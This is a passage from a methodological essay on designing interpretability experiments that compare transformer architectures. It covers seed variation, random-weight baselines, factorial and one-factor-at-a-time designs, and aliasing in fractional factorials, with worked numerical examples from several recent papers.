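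Weight decay had a significant effect at every depth, but it pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting. Averaging its effect over the three depths would therefore understate how much it matters. Two-layer models leaned towards nesting most, while one-layer models never learned it and three-layer models varied enormously.

Seeds also affected the score. When Li and colleagues held the settings fixed and changed only the initial weights or only the data order, the score often changed by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The initial weights and the data order had about the same influence.

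The 15 runs per combination also estimate the mean less precisely than 15 independent runs would, because they reuse five initialisations and three data orders. If the effects of the two sources were additive, with variance *v* each, the variance of the mean would be *v*/5 + *v*/3, or 0.53*v*. Fifteen runs with separate seeds would give 2*v*/15, or 0.13*v*. In that extreme case, the 15 runs estimate the mean less precisely than four independent runs would. If most of the variation came from particular pairings of initialisation and data order, they would be nearly as precise as 15 independent runs. Crossing the two sources shows how much each matters, but a team that only wants a precise mean would do better to give every run its own initialisation and data order.

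### An interpretability finding can depend on the seed

Li and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which they call hierarchical heads, separate the positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the test strings. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none of the deeper models had one in the first layer.

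Depth, head count and weight decay predicted which models would learn nesting better than the attention heads did, provided the prediction could draw on other models with the same settings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When Li and colleagues left out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay and predicted those models from the rest, the settings' score fell to 0.54, while the heads' score fell only to 0.73. Knowing how some architectures behaved was therefore little help in predicting a new one, which makes sense if the effect of weight decay changes with depth.

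The effect of chance is easier to see in Li and colleagues' second task, because all 79 models had the same six-layer architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds. The models turned statements into questions, and the researchers looked for an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models (75%).

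A researcher who had trained only one of these models would have had a one in four chance of concluding that the architecture doesn't produce the head. If two architectures both produced it in 75% of runs, and the researcher trained each once, there would be a 38% chance of finding the head in only one of the two models, which would look like an effect of architecture.

### When the mean describes no model

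The mean is a poor summary when results from different seeds fall into separate groups. Of the 30 one-layer parentheses models trained without weight decay, 18 scored about 55% and the other 12 learned to count, which gives a score near 0%. Their average is about 33%, a score that no model had. Readers could take this average to mean that the models were a third of the way to learning nesting, but none of them had learned it.

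*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in models that learn addition. At many model sizes, some seeds generalise well to numbers longer than those in training and others generalise badly, with few in between. If a researcher trains only one seed per size, the results may rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on which group each run falls into. The same effect could produce an apparent threshold in depth or width.

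When some runs develop a behaviour and others don't, an architectural property can change the share of runs that develop it or how strongly those runs show it. Either change can produce the same mean, so researchers should plot every run and report the share and the strength separately. Estimating the share takes many runs. If the true share is 50% and each run scores either 0 or 100, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 50% and 80%, researchers need about 39 runs per architecture.

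### What multi-seed language models show

Researchers are unlikely to train 39 copies of a large language model to study its heads, but the repeated Pythia runs in *PolyPythias*, which go up to 410 million parameters, give some idea of how much seeds matter in ordinary pretraining. Average accuracy on standard tests and the amount of linguistic information that could be read from the models' internal vectors were both mostly consistent across seeds for models of the same size.

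The answers to individual questions were much less consistent. The paper measures agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers, and finds values around 0.5. On questions with four equally likely options, this means that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while getting quite different questions right. The spread between seeds depends on the measure, so a small spread in loss or accuracy does not guarantee a small spread in a circuit score.

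In two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and the final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. No run at the four smaller sizes did this. Separating depth from width in Pythia depends heavily on the 410M model. The original release wasn't one of the two outlier runs, but a researcher with only that release could not have known this.

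The suite also includes a few runs at 160 million parameters that change only the initial weights or only the data order. Researchers can use these runs to check which of the two causes a finding to vary.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured seed variation in the heads themselves. They trained 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each of those with 2, 4 or 8 layers and five for each of those with 12. For every head in one model, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another seed, comparing attention patterns on the same prompts:

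$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\,\operatorname{sim}(h, h_j^{(n)})$$

Here $h_j^{(n)}$ is head *j* in the *n*-th of the other models, sim is the average cosine similarity (1 means two patterns have the same shape), and *N* is the number of seeds. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. Adding weight decay made the heads considerably more stable.

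This suggests that studies of middle-layer heads need more seeds than studies of early-layer heads. The trend with depth is less certain at 12 layers because those models were also trained on a different, larger corpus and had only five seeds each.

### Measures that change meaning with the architecture

Bali and colleagues' score also shows how a measure can favour one architecture. It takes the best match among all the heads in a layer, so a layer with more heads has more chances of a good match. If similarities were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 8 would average 0.89 and the best of 16 0.94. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across all layers, the scores rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates. A comparison between 8-head and 16-head models would therefore need a correction, such as drawing 8 candidates at random from each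 layer of 16.

Using the highest induction score of any head as the response variable in an architectural experiment favours models with more heads. With 8 heads per layer, an 8-layer model has 64 chances at a high score, while a 4-layer model has 32. Counting the heads above a threshold also favours larger models, but dividing by the total number of heads can overcorrect. If a task takes two heads regardless of model size, their share falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 32 when the number of heads doubles from 32 to 64, even though the mechanism is the same. Researchers should report both the count and the share, and say which one their claim is about.

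Ablations also need a common unit, as the comparison of Pythia's query heads with Qwen's shared key/value heads showed. Li and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their parentheses models. Removing only the hierarchical heads would have removed none from some models and two or more from others, which they call an "unequal footing". Instead, they made every head in every model attend equally to all earlier tokens. This treats models with and without hierarchical heads alike, but it still disrupts 12 heads in the largest models and 4 in the smallest of the two-layer ones. They also applied this change to one head at a time and found the same pattern with weaker effects, which makes the result more convincing.

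A mechanism's location is similarly ambiguous. Layer 2 is halfway through a 4-layer model but 8% of the way through a 24-layer one. If researchers measure location as a fraction of depth, a mechanism that always forms in layer 2 seems to move towards the start as models get deeper. One that always forms halfway through seems to move later if they use layer numbers.

Some mechanisms, such as standard induction heads, have a fixed earliest layer. Other patterns, such as the unstable middle layers, are easier to describe as fractions of total depth, though a two-layer model has no middle layer to compare. To find out which description fits, researchers need models that differ more in depth than the two in Mazaheri's layer sweep. A mechanism in layer 4 of an 8-layer model should be in layer 4 of a 32-layer model if its layer number stays the same, or in layer 16 if its fractional depth does.

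Measures can also fail when a model barely performs the task, because seeds that all score at chance show a misleadingly small spread. In *PolyPythias*, every model scored at chance on four of the eight standard tests, so the search for unusual seeds used only the other four.

Ablation results have the same problem. Suppose guessing gives a score of 25%, and an ablation lowers one model's score from 90% to 57.5% and another's from 35% to 30%. Each model has lost half of its ability above chance. But a 2-point error in the ablated score would change the estimated loss by 20 percentage points for the second model, compared with about 3 for the first.

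Dropping the weak models can bias the comparison, because success at the task may depend on the architecture. If five of ten 4-layer runs and all ten 8-layer runs learn a task, comparing only the successful runs means comparing a selected half of the shallow runs with all the deep ones. Using an easier task that every model can do avoids this problem. Otherwise, researchers can report task performance as a separate outcome and limit the claim about the mechanism to models that have learned the task.

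### Controls with random weights

A measure can give a high score to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study. The researchers in that study put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number.

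Méloux and colleagues list reports of similar failures for most kinds of interpretability method, including circuit discovery. As a remedy, they propose applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If *B* random networks give scores $T_b$ and the trained network scores $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where # counts the random networks that do at least as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a finding is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. Using more of them costs little, because random networks need no training.

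They tried this on probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a property off a network's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from that of probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn from them that "dreadful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

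In a third test, of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The final layers passed. This control is stricter in one respect, because it removes whatever the word vectors contribute on their own. Researchers therefore have to choose what to randomise based on which part of the network they want to credit.

Random controls are particularly useful for comparing architectures, because a random network's score can depend on its shape. A wider network gives a probe more numbers to work with, even if they are meaningless. In a hypothetical example, a probe scores 80% on a narrow trained model and 85% on a wide one, while the random versions score 60% and 72%. The wide model scores higher, but training added 20 points to the narrow model and only 13 to the wide one. Each architecture therefore needs its own random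 baseline. It also needs several trained seeds, because the random baseline doesn't measure how trained models vary.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. A method can clear it and still pick one explanation from many that fit equally well. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. They went through its possible subnetworks and found many that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. If a search finds different circuits in two architectures, the difference may come from which of several equally good circuits the search happened to return. Repeating the search on a single trained model, with different prompts or search settings, shows how much the result varies when the architecture stays the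 same.

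## Full factorial designs and one-factor-at-a-time comparisons

After finding a measure that works on all its candidate architectures and estimating how much scores vary between seeds, a team has to decide which architectures to train. Many researchers use a one-factor-at-a-time design, in which they train a baseline model and variants that each change one property. In an early large example, Narang and colleagues (2021) added published transformer modifications to a shared baseline, mostly one at a time, and found that few gave a meaningful improvement.

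A full factorial design includes every combination of factor levels, so it takes more runs than changing one factor at a time. But every run helps to estimate every effect, and the results also reveal interactions between factors.

### Main effects and interactions

In an invented example, a team trains models with 4 or 8 layers and a width of 256 or 512, all on the same text and with the same head dimension. The response variable is an interpretability score out of 100.

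| | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 40 | 46 |
| 8 layers | 50 | 56 |

Let $y_{+-}$ be the score at the high level of depth and the low level of width, and so on for the other three cells. The main effect of depth is the change from 4 to 8 layers, averaged over the two widths, and the main effect of width is defined in the same way:

$$E_D = \frac{(y_{+-} - y_{--}) + (y_{++} - y_{-+})}{2} \qquad E_W = \frac{(y_{-+} - y_{--}) + (y_{++} - y_{+-})}{2}$$

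The interaction is half the difference between the effect of depth in wide models and its effect in narrow ones:

$$I_{DW} = \frac{(y_{++} - y_{-+}) - (y_{+-} - y_{--})}{2}$$

Here, depth adds 50 − 40 = 10 points in narrow models and 56 − 46 = 10 in wide ones, so its main effect is 10. Width adds 6 points at both depths, so its main effect is 6. The interaction is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, so any three of the scores determine the fourth.

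The second table has an interaction.

| | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 40 | 42 |
| 8 layers | 46 | 60 |

Depth now adds 6 points in narrow models and 18 in wide ones, so its main effect is 12. Width adds 2 points in shallow models and 14 in deep ones, so its main effect is 8. The interaction is (18 − 6)/2 = 6, or equivalently (14 − 2)/2 = 6 using width. Halving the difference is a convention that makes the interaction as precise as the main effects. Some authors don't halve it, which doubles the figure.

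A one-factor-at-a-time design would include only the models that scored 40, 42 and 46. The team would conclude that depth adds 6 points and width adds 2. They would then expect a model that is both deep and wide to score 48, but it scores 60.

When an interaction is large, a main effect averages over very different cases. The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues is close to a two-by-two factorial with a large interaction. Its factors are the number of layers (one or two) and the type of key (ordinary or smeared). If a model scores 1 when it develops strong in-context learning and 0 when it doesn't, only the one-layer model with ordinary keys scores 0. A second layer adds 1 with ordinary keys and nothing with smeared keys, so its main effect is 0.5 and the interaction is −0.5. The main effect alone would suggest that a second layer gives half the possible improvement, which is wrong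 for both types of key.

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the team counts induction heads and finds 2 in the shallow narrow model, 6 in the shallow wide one, 4 in the deep narrow one and 12 in the deep wide one. Doubling the depth adds 2 heads in narrow models and 6 in wide ones, so depth and width interact on the scale of raw counts. But it doubles the count in both cases, so they do not interact on a logarithmic scale. A team that reports an interaction should therefore name the scale. If a property raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another, no change of scale that keeps the scores in order will remove the interaction.

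### Three factors in four runs or eight

If the team adds attention type as a third factor, with MHA as the low level and GQA as the high level, the full factorial has eight architectures. A one-factor-at-a-time design that starts from the shallow, narrow model with MHA uses four of them.

| Run | Layers | Width | Attention | Place in the one-factor-at-a-time design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | MHA | baseline |
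| 2 | 8 | 256 | MHA | changes depth |
| 3 | 4 | 512 | MHA | changes width |
| 4 | 8 | 512 | MHA | – |
| 5 | 4 | 256 | GQA | changes attention |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | GQA | – |
| 7 | 4 | 512 | GQA | – |
| 8 | 8 | 512 | GQA | – |

Suppose each run's score varies by chance with variance *s*². In the smaller design, the estimated effect of depth is the score of run 2 minus the score of run 1. The variances of the two scores add, so the estimate has variance 2*s*². In the factorial, the estimate is the average of runs 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average of runs 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each average has variance *s*²/4, so the difference has variance *s*²/2. Grouping the same eight runs differently gives the effects of width and attention type, and the three two-factor interactions, with the same precision. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, the standard error of each effect is 5.7 points in the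 smaller design and 2.8 in the factorial.

To reach *s*²/2 by changing one factor at a time, the team would need 16 runs, with four seeds for each of the four models. It could save one run by giving the baseline six seeds and each variant three, since *s*²/6 + *s*²/3 is also *s*²/2. Either design would take about twice as many runs as the factorial and provide no information about interactions.

The advantage grows with the number of factors. The last column of this table assumes the same number of seeds for every model.

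| Factors | One-factor-at-a-time runs | Full factorial runs | One-factor-at-a-time runs for the factorial's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 96 |

The table also shows the weakness of the full factorial design. Its 32 runs are efficient, but a team that can complete only eight runs cannot use it.

The factorial's higher precision also applies only to effects averaged over the other factors. If the team wants the effect of depth specifically in narrow models with MHA, and won't assume anything about interactions, only runs 1 and 2 are relevant. The variance is then 2*s*², as in the smaller design. If the team assumes no three-factor interaction (meaning the interaction between depth and width is the same for both types of attention), the variance falls only to 1.5*s*².

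The smaller design also uses the same baseline run for all three of its estimates. If the baseline has an unlucky seed and scores 5 points too low, every change looks 5 points better than it is. When a paper reports several small improvements over a single baseline run, an unusually low score on that run may explain all of them.

Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, points out that the eight-run factorial can be seen as two one-factor-at-a-time experiments. The first consists of runs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second starts from the opposite corner, run 8, and lowers a different factor in each of runs 7, 6 and 4. Comparing the two shows what the extra runs provide. If depth adds 6 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, either its effect depends on at least one of the other factors or the difference is due to chance.

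### Fisher's objection

Fisher argued that researchers should use factorial experiments to study a carefully planned set of questions together, because the answer to one question often depends on another that they have not yet asked. Agricultural researchers at the time commonly held that they should study one question at a time, a view he called "wholly mistaken".

An industrial example shows what can be lost this way. Engineers at SKF, a bearing manufacturer, planned to test a cheaper cage, the part that holds the balls apart. A statistician showed them they could test two more factors in the same eight runs, so they added heat treatment and osculation, which is how closely the outer ring curves around the balls. The cage made little difference. The table gives the relative life of the bearings for the other two factors.

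| | Standard osculation | Changed osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Changed heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

The two changes add 3 and 5 units of life to the standard bearing when made separately, and 88 when made together. An engineer who tested each change alone against the standard bearing would probably have dismissed both, and manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades without noticing the combined effect.

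Interactions this strong may be rare in neural networks, but an ordinary induction head has a somewhat similar structure because it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### The case for changing one factor at a time

The statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended one-factor-at-a-time experiments in 1973, mainly because the experimenter learns something from every run. A team that trains a baseline and then a deeper model can estimate the effect of depth after two runs, and that estimate is still usable if the project then loses its computing budget. A factorial experiment stopped halfway, with its runs done in an arbitrary order, may be much harder to interpret.

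According to Foster, Daniel thought these experiments were suitable only for effects of about four times the noise or more, because they cannot estimate interactions and are vulnerable to gradual changes over time. This threshold is sensible. If *s* is the standard deviation of a single run, the standard error of a difference between two runs is 1.4*s*, so an effect of 4*s* is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, the method is suitable for effects of 16 points or more.

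Daniel also distinguished several ways of ordering the runs. In his standard plan, every variant starts from the same baseline. In his strict plan, each run keeps all the earlier changes, so the sequence might be the baseline, then a deeper model, then one that is deeper and wider, then one that also has GQA. Machine-learning papers often present improvements this way. Each step is a fair comparison between two models, but the measured effect of a change can depend on when it is made. In the second invented table, increasing width adds 14 points after depth has been increased, but only 2 points before.

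Another of his plans suits experiments where some factors are harder to change than others. The experimenter moves the easy factor through its whole range, changes the hard ones, and repeats the sweep. In model training, the amount of training text is an easy factor, since one run with saved checkpoints covers many values.

An adaptive version uses each result to choose the next run. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) sets out the rules. The experimenter starts from a baseline and changes one factor. If the response is better than the best so far, the experimenter keeps the change, and otherwise reverses it before changing the next factor. In the paper's made-up example with seven factors, the baseline scores 6.5. Changing factor A gives 7.5, so the experimenter keeps that change. Changing B gives 6.7, so the experimenter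 reverses it. Changing C gives 6.9, which is higher than the previous run but lower than the best, so the experimenter reverses that too. Changing D gives 10.1, and none of the last three changes improves on that, so after eight runs the experimenter settles on changing A and D.

With this procedure, the experimenter would have found the long-lasting bearing by keeping the new heat treatment after the rise from 18 to 21, then adding the new osculation to reach 106. But if chance had made the first change look harmful, the experimenter would have reversed it and ended with 23. The method therefore works best when noise is low.

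Frey and colleagues studied when the adaptive method beats a more conventional plan, using 27 published full factorial experiments from science and engineering that contained 66 responses. Since a full factorial includes every combination of factor levels, they could look up what any smaller plan would have found. They compared the adaptive method with orthogonal arrays, which are subsets of the full factorial in which each level of a factor appears equally often. They gave both methods the same number of runs and repeated each simulation 1,000 times at several levels of added noise.

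They measured the strength of interactions as a share of all the variation that the factors cause:

$$\text{interaction strength} = \frac{SS_{\text{INT}}}{SS_{\text{ME}} + SS_{\text{INT}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{ME}}$ is the sum of squares due to main effects and $SS_{\text{INT}}$ is the sum due to interactions. The adaptive method tended to achieve the larger improvement when noise was less than a quarter as strong as the factor effects, or when interaction strength was above 0.25. In the bearing table, the main effects are 43 and 45 and the interaction is 40, so the interaction strength is 40²/(43² + 45² + 40²), or 0.29. In the second table of depth and width, it is 6²/(12² + 8² + 6²), or 0.15. The four scores in that table have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so seed variation of 4 points would be about half as strong as the factor effects. A balanced plan is therefore the better choice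 for the invented architectural experiment on both criteria.

Frey and Wang later supported these findings with theorems about a mathematical model of such experiments. The adaptive method achieves much of the possible improvement if noise is not large compared with the main effects. It also exploits two-factor interactions when they are large.

These results are convincing for an engineer who wants a better product, but attribution is a different aim. Frey and colleagues measured how much a response improved, and they acknowledge that the adaptive method gives less information to explain the improvement. After the three bearing runs, the engineer would know that the last change added 85 units, but not whether that gain depended on the new heat treatment, because no run tested the new osculation alone. An interpretability researcher would usually want to know about that dependence. The adaptive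 method would suit someone who only wants to find the most interpretable architecture they can.

One-factor-at-a-time runs are also useful before a larger experiment. Foster recommends them when nobody yet knows sensible ranges for the factors. A team could use a few such runs to find out which depths train properly, then reuse those runs in the factorial if their factor levels match the design's.

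The risk of a failed run is a weaker argument for changing one factor at a time than it first appears. In that design, the team loses only the estimate for attention type if the GQA variant fails to train, but it loses all three estimates if the baseline fails. If one of the eight factorial runs fails, the team can still estimate every main effect by assuming that there is no three-factor interaction. The variance of each main effect then rises from *s*²/2 to *s*², which is still half the variance in the one-factor-at-a-time design. In either design, a failure caused by the architecture itself is harder to fix, because retraining with a new seed may not help.

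### The Sparse Transformer grid

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a full factorial but measured only part of it. They wanted a language model whose neurons (the units in its MLPs) are easy to interpret, so that researchers could use it to test other interpretability methods. In most language models, a single neuron responds to many unrelated things.

The researchers trained five-layer models with a width of 256 on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and varied two factors. The first is the width of the MLP, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times the model's width. The second is how many neurons in each MLP can be active for any one token. The sparse models keep only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 strongest activations and set the rest to zero, while the dense models have no limit. All 35 combinations were trained for about 4.9 billion tokens each,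 with the same seed and data order.

To score a model, they sampled 100 neurons. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activated it most. It then used only this description to judge whether the neuron would be active in 20 other passages, of which half were positive examples. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues report this score for only four of the 35 models. One is a dense model with an MLP width of four times the model's width, which scored 0.605. The other three belong to a two-by-two table with one empty cell:

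| | MLP width × 1 | MLP width × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.565 | 0.667 |
| Sparse (8 active neurons) | not reported | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model adds 0.102, and making the wide model sparse adds 0.199. This is Daniel's strict plan, in which the second change comes on top of the first. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the higher score of the sparse model to sparsity rather than width. That is right for the comparison between the two wide models, which have the same number of neurons. But the result doesn't show whether sparsity would have the same effect in a narrow model, and the answer depends entirely on the missing score:

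| Missing score, if it were | Effect of sparsity in the narrow model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.035 | 0.082 |
| 0.764 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.866 | 0.301 | −0.051 |

In the first case, sparsity does little without a wide MLP. In the last, the sparse model doesn't need the extra width. The paper predicts that neurons will specialise when the MLP is wide *and* few of them are active, which suggests something closer to the first case. A limit of eight active neurons is also much stricter in the wide MLP, where it allows only 0.1% of the 8,192 neurons to be active, than in the narrow one, where it allows 3% of 256.

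Anyone could fill the empty cell by scoring the narrow sparse model, which needs no training because the researchers have released all 35 models. Ideally, the other 30 would be scored too. Measuring how much the scores vary between seeds would require new training runs, because each architecture was trained with only one seed. The published 95% intervals, about 0.05 either side of each score, therefore cannot cover that variation.

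The same grid does contain clear evidence of an interaction in another response, the share of neurons that are dead, meaning almost never active. With eight active neurons per token, this share is 3.5% when the MLP is 32 times the model's width and 22.9% when it is 64 times. With 16 active neurons, it is 15.7% at the larger width, while dead neurons are negligible in the narrower models. A wide MLP and a strict limit on active neurons cause many deaths only in combination.

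### Why the losses look more separable than they are

Korznikov and colleagues measured loss on every model and concluded that MLP width and sparsity contribute to it almost separately. Part of their evidence is a singular value decomposition of the table of losses, which splits the table into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one row pattern and one column pattern. Each simpler table has a singular value that measures its size, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first two singular values are 7.91 and 0.08, so the product of one width pattern and one sparsity pattern reproduces the losses almost perfectly.

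The trouble is that the losses are all close to 1.5, and the researchers didn't subtract this average first. A table with the same number in every cell is already a perfect product of two patterns. An example with two levels per factor shows how misleading this can be:

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Sparse | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Both main effects are zero, and all the variation comes from the interaction. Greater width lowers the loss for dense models and raises it for sparse ones. Yet the singular values are 2.90 and 0.10, which would look like strong evidence that the two factors act separately.

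In the real table, the first value is mostly the average loss as well. If 28 cells all held 1.495, the first singular value would be 1.495 × √28 = 7.91. The paper describes the table as having 35 entries, but this figure fits the 28 sparse models much better. A more useful comparison is between the second value and the effects of the two factors. The paper fits the losses with the formula

$$\mathcal{L}(M, K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

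where *M* is the MLP width as a multiple of the model's width and *K* is the number of active neurons. Across the 28 sparse models, the fitted effect of MLP width has a size of about 0.42 in the same units as the singular values, and the fitted effect of sparsity about 0.09. The second singular value, 0.08, is therefore tiny beside the average loss but nearly as large as the whole effect of sparsity.

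With one run per architecture, that leftover variation could come from differences between seeds as well as from an interaction. The formula explains 94.4% of the variation in loss, but this is not strong evidence for separate effects because most of it comes from MLP width. Sparsity accounts for only about 4%, less than the 5.6% that the formula leaves unexplained. A better test would subtract the overall average and both main effects from the table and compare what remains with the variation between repeated runs.

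### Two thousand mixture-of-experts runs

The largest recent experiment of this kind concerns mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, in which a router chooses which small MLPs, or experts, process each token. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 such models to find out whether designers can choose the size and number of experts independently. They measured prediction loss and benchmark performance, not interpretability.

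Their main grid crosses seven expert sizes with ten expert counts. Size is the width of an expert as a fraction of an ordinary MLP's width, from 1 down to 1/64, and the counts run from 2 to 1,024. They repeated the grid at seven model scales, from about 10 million to 300 million parameters active per token. The grid is an incomplete factorial because some combinations are too large to train and others are impossible. To keep the computation per token constant, a model with experts of size 1/64 has to use 64 of them at once, which it can't do if it has only two. The researchers tested other choices, such as adding an expert that every token uses, on selected configurations.

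The design also has an identity much like the one that links depth, width and parameter count. If *n* is the number of experts and *g* their size, the ratio of total to active MLP parameters is

$$s = n \cdot g$$

The effect of larger experts therefore depends on what stays fixed. At a fixed number of experts, larger ones usually helped, because the model had more parameters. At a fixed total parameter count, larger experts mean fewer of them, and an intermediate size was best. Expert size is also completely confounded with the number of experts active at once, which is always 1/*g*. Loss generally improved as experts grew to half the size of an ordinary MLP, then worsened at full size. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suspect that the router learns poorly when each token uses only one expert. If so, the worsening is due to the number of experts in use rather than their size. A two-level design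 comparing only the smallest and largest experts would have missed the turning point.

Several results are about interactions:

- **Expert size and total parameters:** at a given model scale, the best size hardly changed as the total grew, so this interaction is small.
- **Expert size and model scale:** the best size was between 1/4 and 1/2 at 50 million active parameters, between 1/8 and 1/4 at 110 million, and 1/8 or less at 300 million.
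- **Load balancing and number of experts:** one method of spreading tokens evenly among experts made no clear difference up to 128 experts but increased the loss at higher counts.
- **Experts and training data:** at 10 million active parameters, models with experts did worse than ordinary ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion.

A team that tested the load-balancing method only on models with 64 experts would have called it harmless. The last result is an interaction that no change of measurement scale could remove, because the effect changes sign.

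The result for model scale is harder to interpret because "scale" combines depth, width, number of heads and amount of training. The smallest model has 3 layers and a width of 48, the largest has 12 layers and a width of 832, and each trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. All the models also used the same learning rate, though preliminary tests showed that the best rate varies with both active and total parameters. The researchers chose a rate close to the best one for their larger models, so the smaller ones may have been at a disadvantage. The shift in the best expert size is useful to someone designing a model, but it can't be attributed to any single property.

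To check the effect of random seeds, Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained two configurations with 50 million active parameters using five seeds each, and the loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. But the ordinary model had an average loss of 5.38 and the mixture-of-experts model 5.70, whereas the main text reports that even poor mixture-of-experts configurations often beat ordinary models at this scale. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. The low variation between seeds is reassuring only if these ten runs are comparable with the main experiment.

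A grid can separate the effects of expert size and expert count, which one earlier study could not do because it tied the two together. That study recommended much smaller experts than Li, Rothermel and colleagues did, and they think this limitation probably explains the difference. Their explanation is plausible, although the studies may differ in other ways. Changing one factor at a time can still give the same result as a grid. OLMoE tested its design choices this way, at one model scale, and also found that an expert shared by every token made the model worse.

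## Fractional factorial designs and aliasing

Few groups can train a grid of two thousand models. A fractional factorial design requires only a half, a quarter or less of the runs in the full grid. As a result, some effects are aliased, meaning that the design cannot separate them from one another, but the team chooses in advance which effects those are.

### Three factors in four models

Suppose a team wants to study depth (A), width (B) and key/value sharing (C) but can train only four models. It writes − for the low level of a factor and + for the high level. It lists the four combinations of A and B, then multiplies the two signs in each row to get the level of C. This rule, C = AB, is called the design's generator.

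| A: layers | B: width | C = AB: attention | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| − (4) | − (256) | + (GQA) | 43 |
| + (8) | − (256) | − (MHA) | 50 |
| − (4) | + (512) | − (MHA) | 46 |
| + (8) | + (512) | + (GQA) | 59 |

Each level of each factor occurs in two models, and the levels of any two factors occur in all four combinations. For example, the two 8-layer models include one of each width and one of each attention type. The design therefore separates the effect of depth from the effect of width, which are mixed in the Pythia suite.

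The invented scores assume that depth adds 10 points, width adds 6, the interaction between them is 3, and attention type has no effect at all. The design gets depth and width right. For attention type, the team subtracts the average of the two MHA models from the average of the two GQA models:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{43 + 59}{2} - \frac{50 + 46}{2} = 51 - 48 = 3$$

The team would report that GQA adds 3 points, when it adds nothing. C and the interaction AB have identical columns of signs, so the calculation is the same for both, and the result estimates their sum, C + AB. Training more seeds of the same four models would only make the estimate of that sum more precise. If GQA subtracted 3 points, the two effects would cancel and the team would report that attention type has no effect.

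Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 also estimated a sum, but its second term was the effect of everything else that differed between the families, much of it unrecorded. Here the second term is only the AB interaction. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that treating the result as the effect of C means assuming that AB is small in comparison.

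The assumption that interactions are negligible can fail badly for interpretability findings. In the smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues, a second layer (A) and smeared keys (B) each have a main effect of 0.5, and their interaction is −0.5. If a team added a third factor (C) that does nothing and set its levels by C = AB, it would estimate an effect of −0.5 for C, as large in magnitude as the real effects of A and B.

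### Four factors in eight models

With eight runs, the team can add position encoding (D), using learned vectors as the low level and rotary encoding as the high level. It writes out the full factorial for A, B and C, then sets D in each run to the product of their signs (D = ABC).

| Run | A: layers | B: width | C: attention | D = ABC: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | MHA | learned |
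| 2 | 8 | 256 | MHA | rotary |
| 3 | 4 | 512 | MHA | rotary |
| 4 | 8 | 512 | MHA | learned |
| 5 | 4 | 256 | GQA | rotary |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | GQA | learned |
| 7 | 4 | 512 | GQA | learned |
| 8 | 8 | 512 | GQA | rotary |

A short algebra gives all the aliases without comparing columns by eye. Multiplying a column of signs by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I, and multiplying any column by I leaves it unchanged. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D therefore gives

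$$I = ABCD$$

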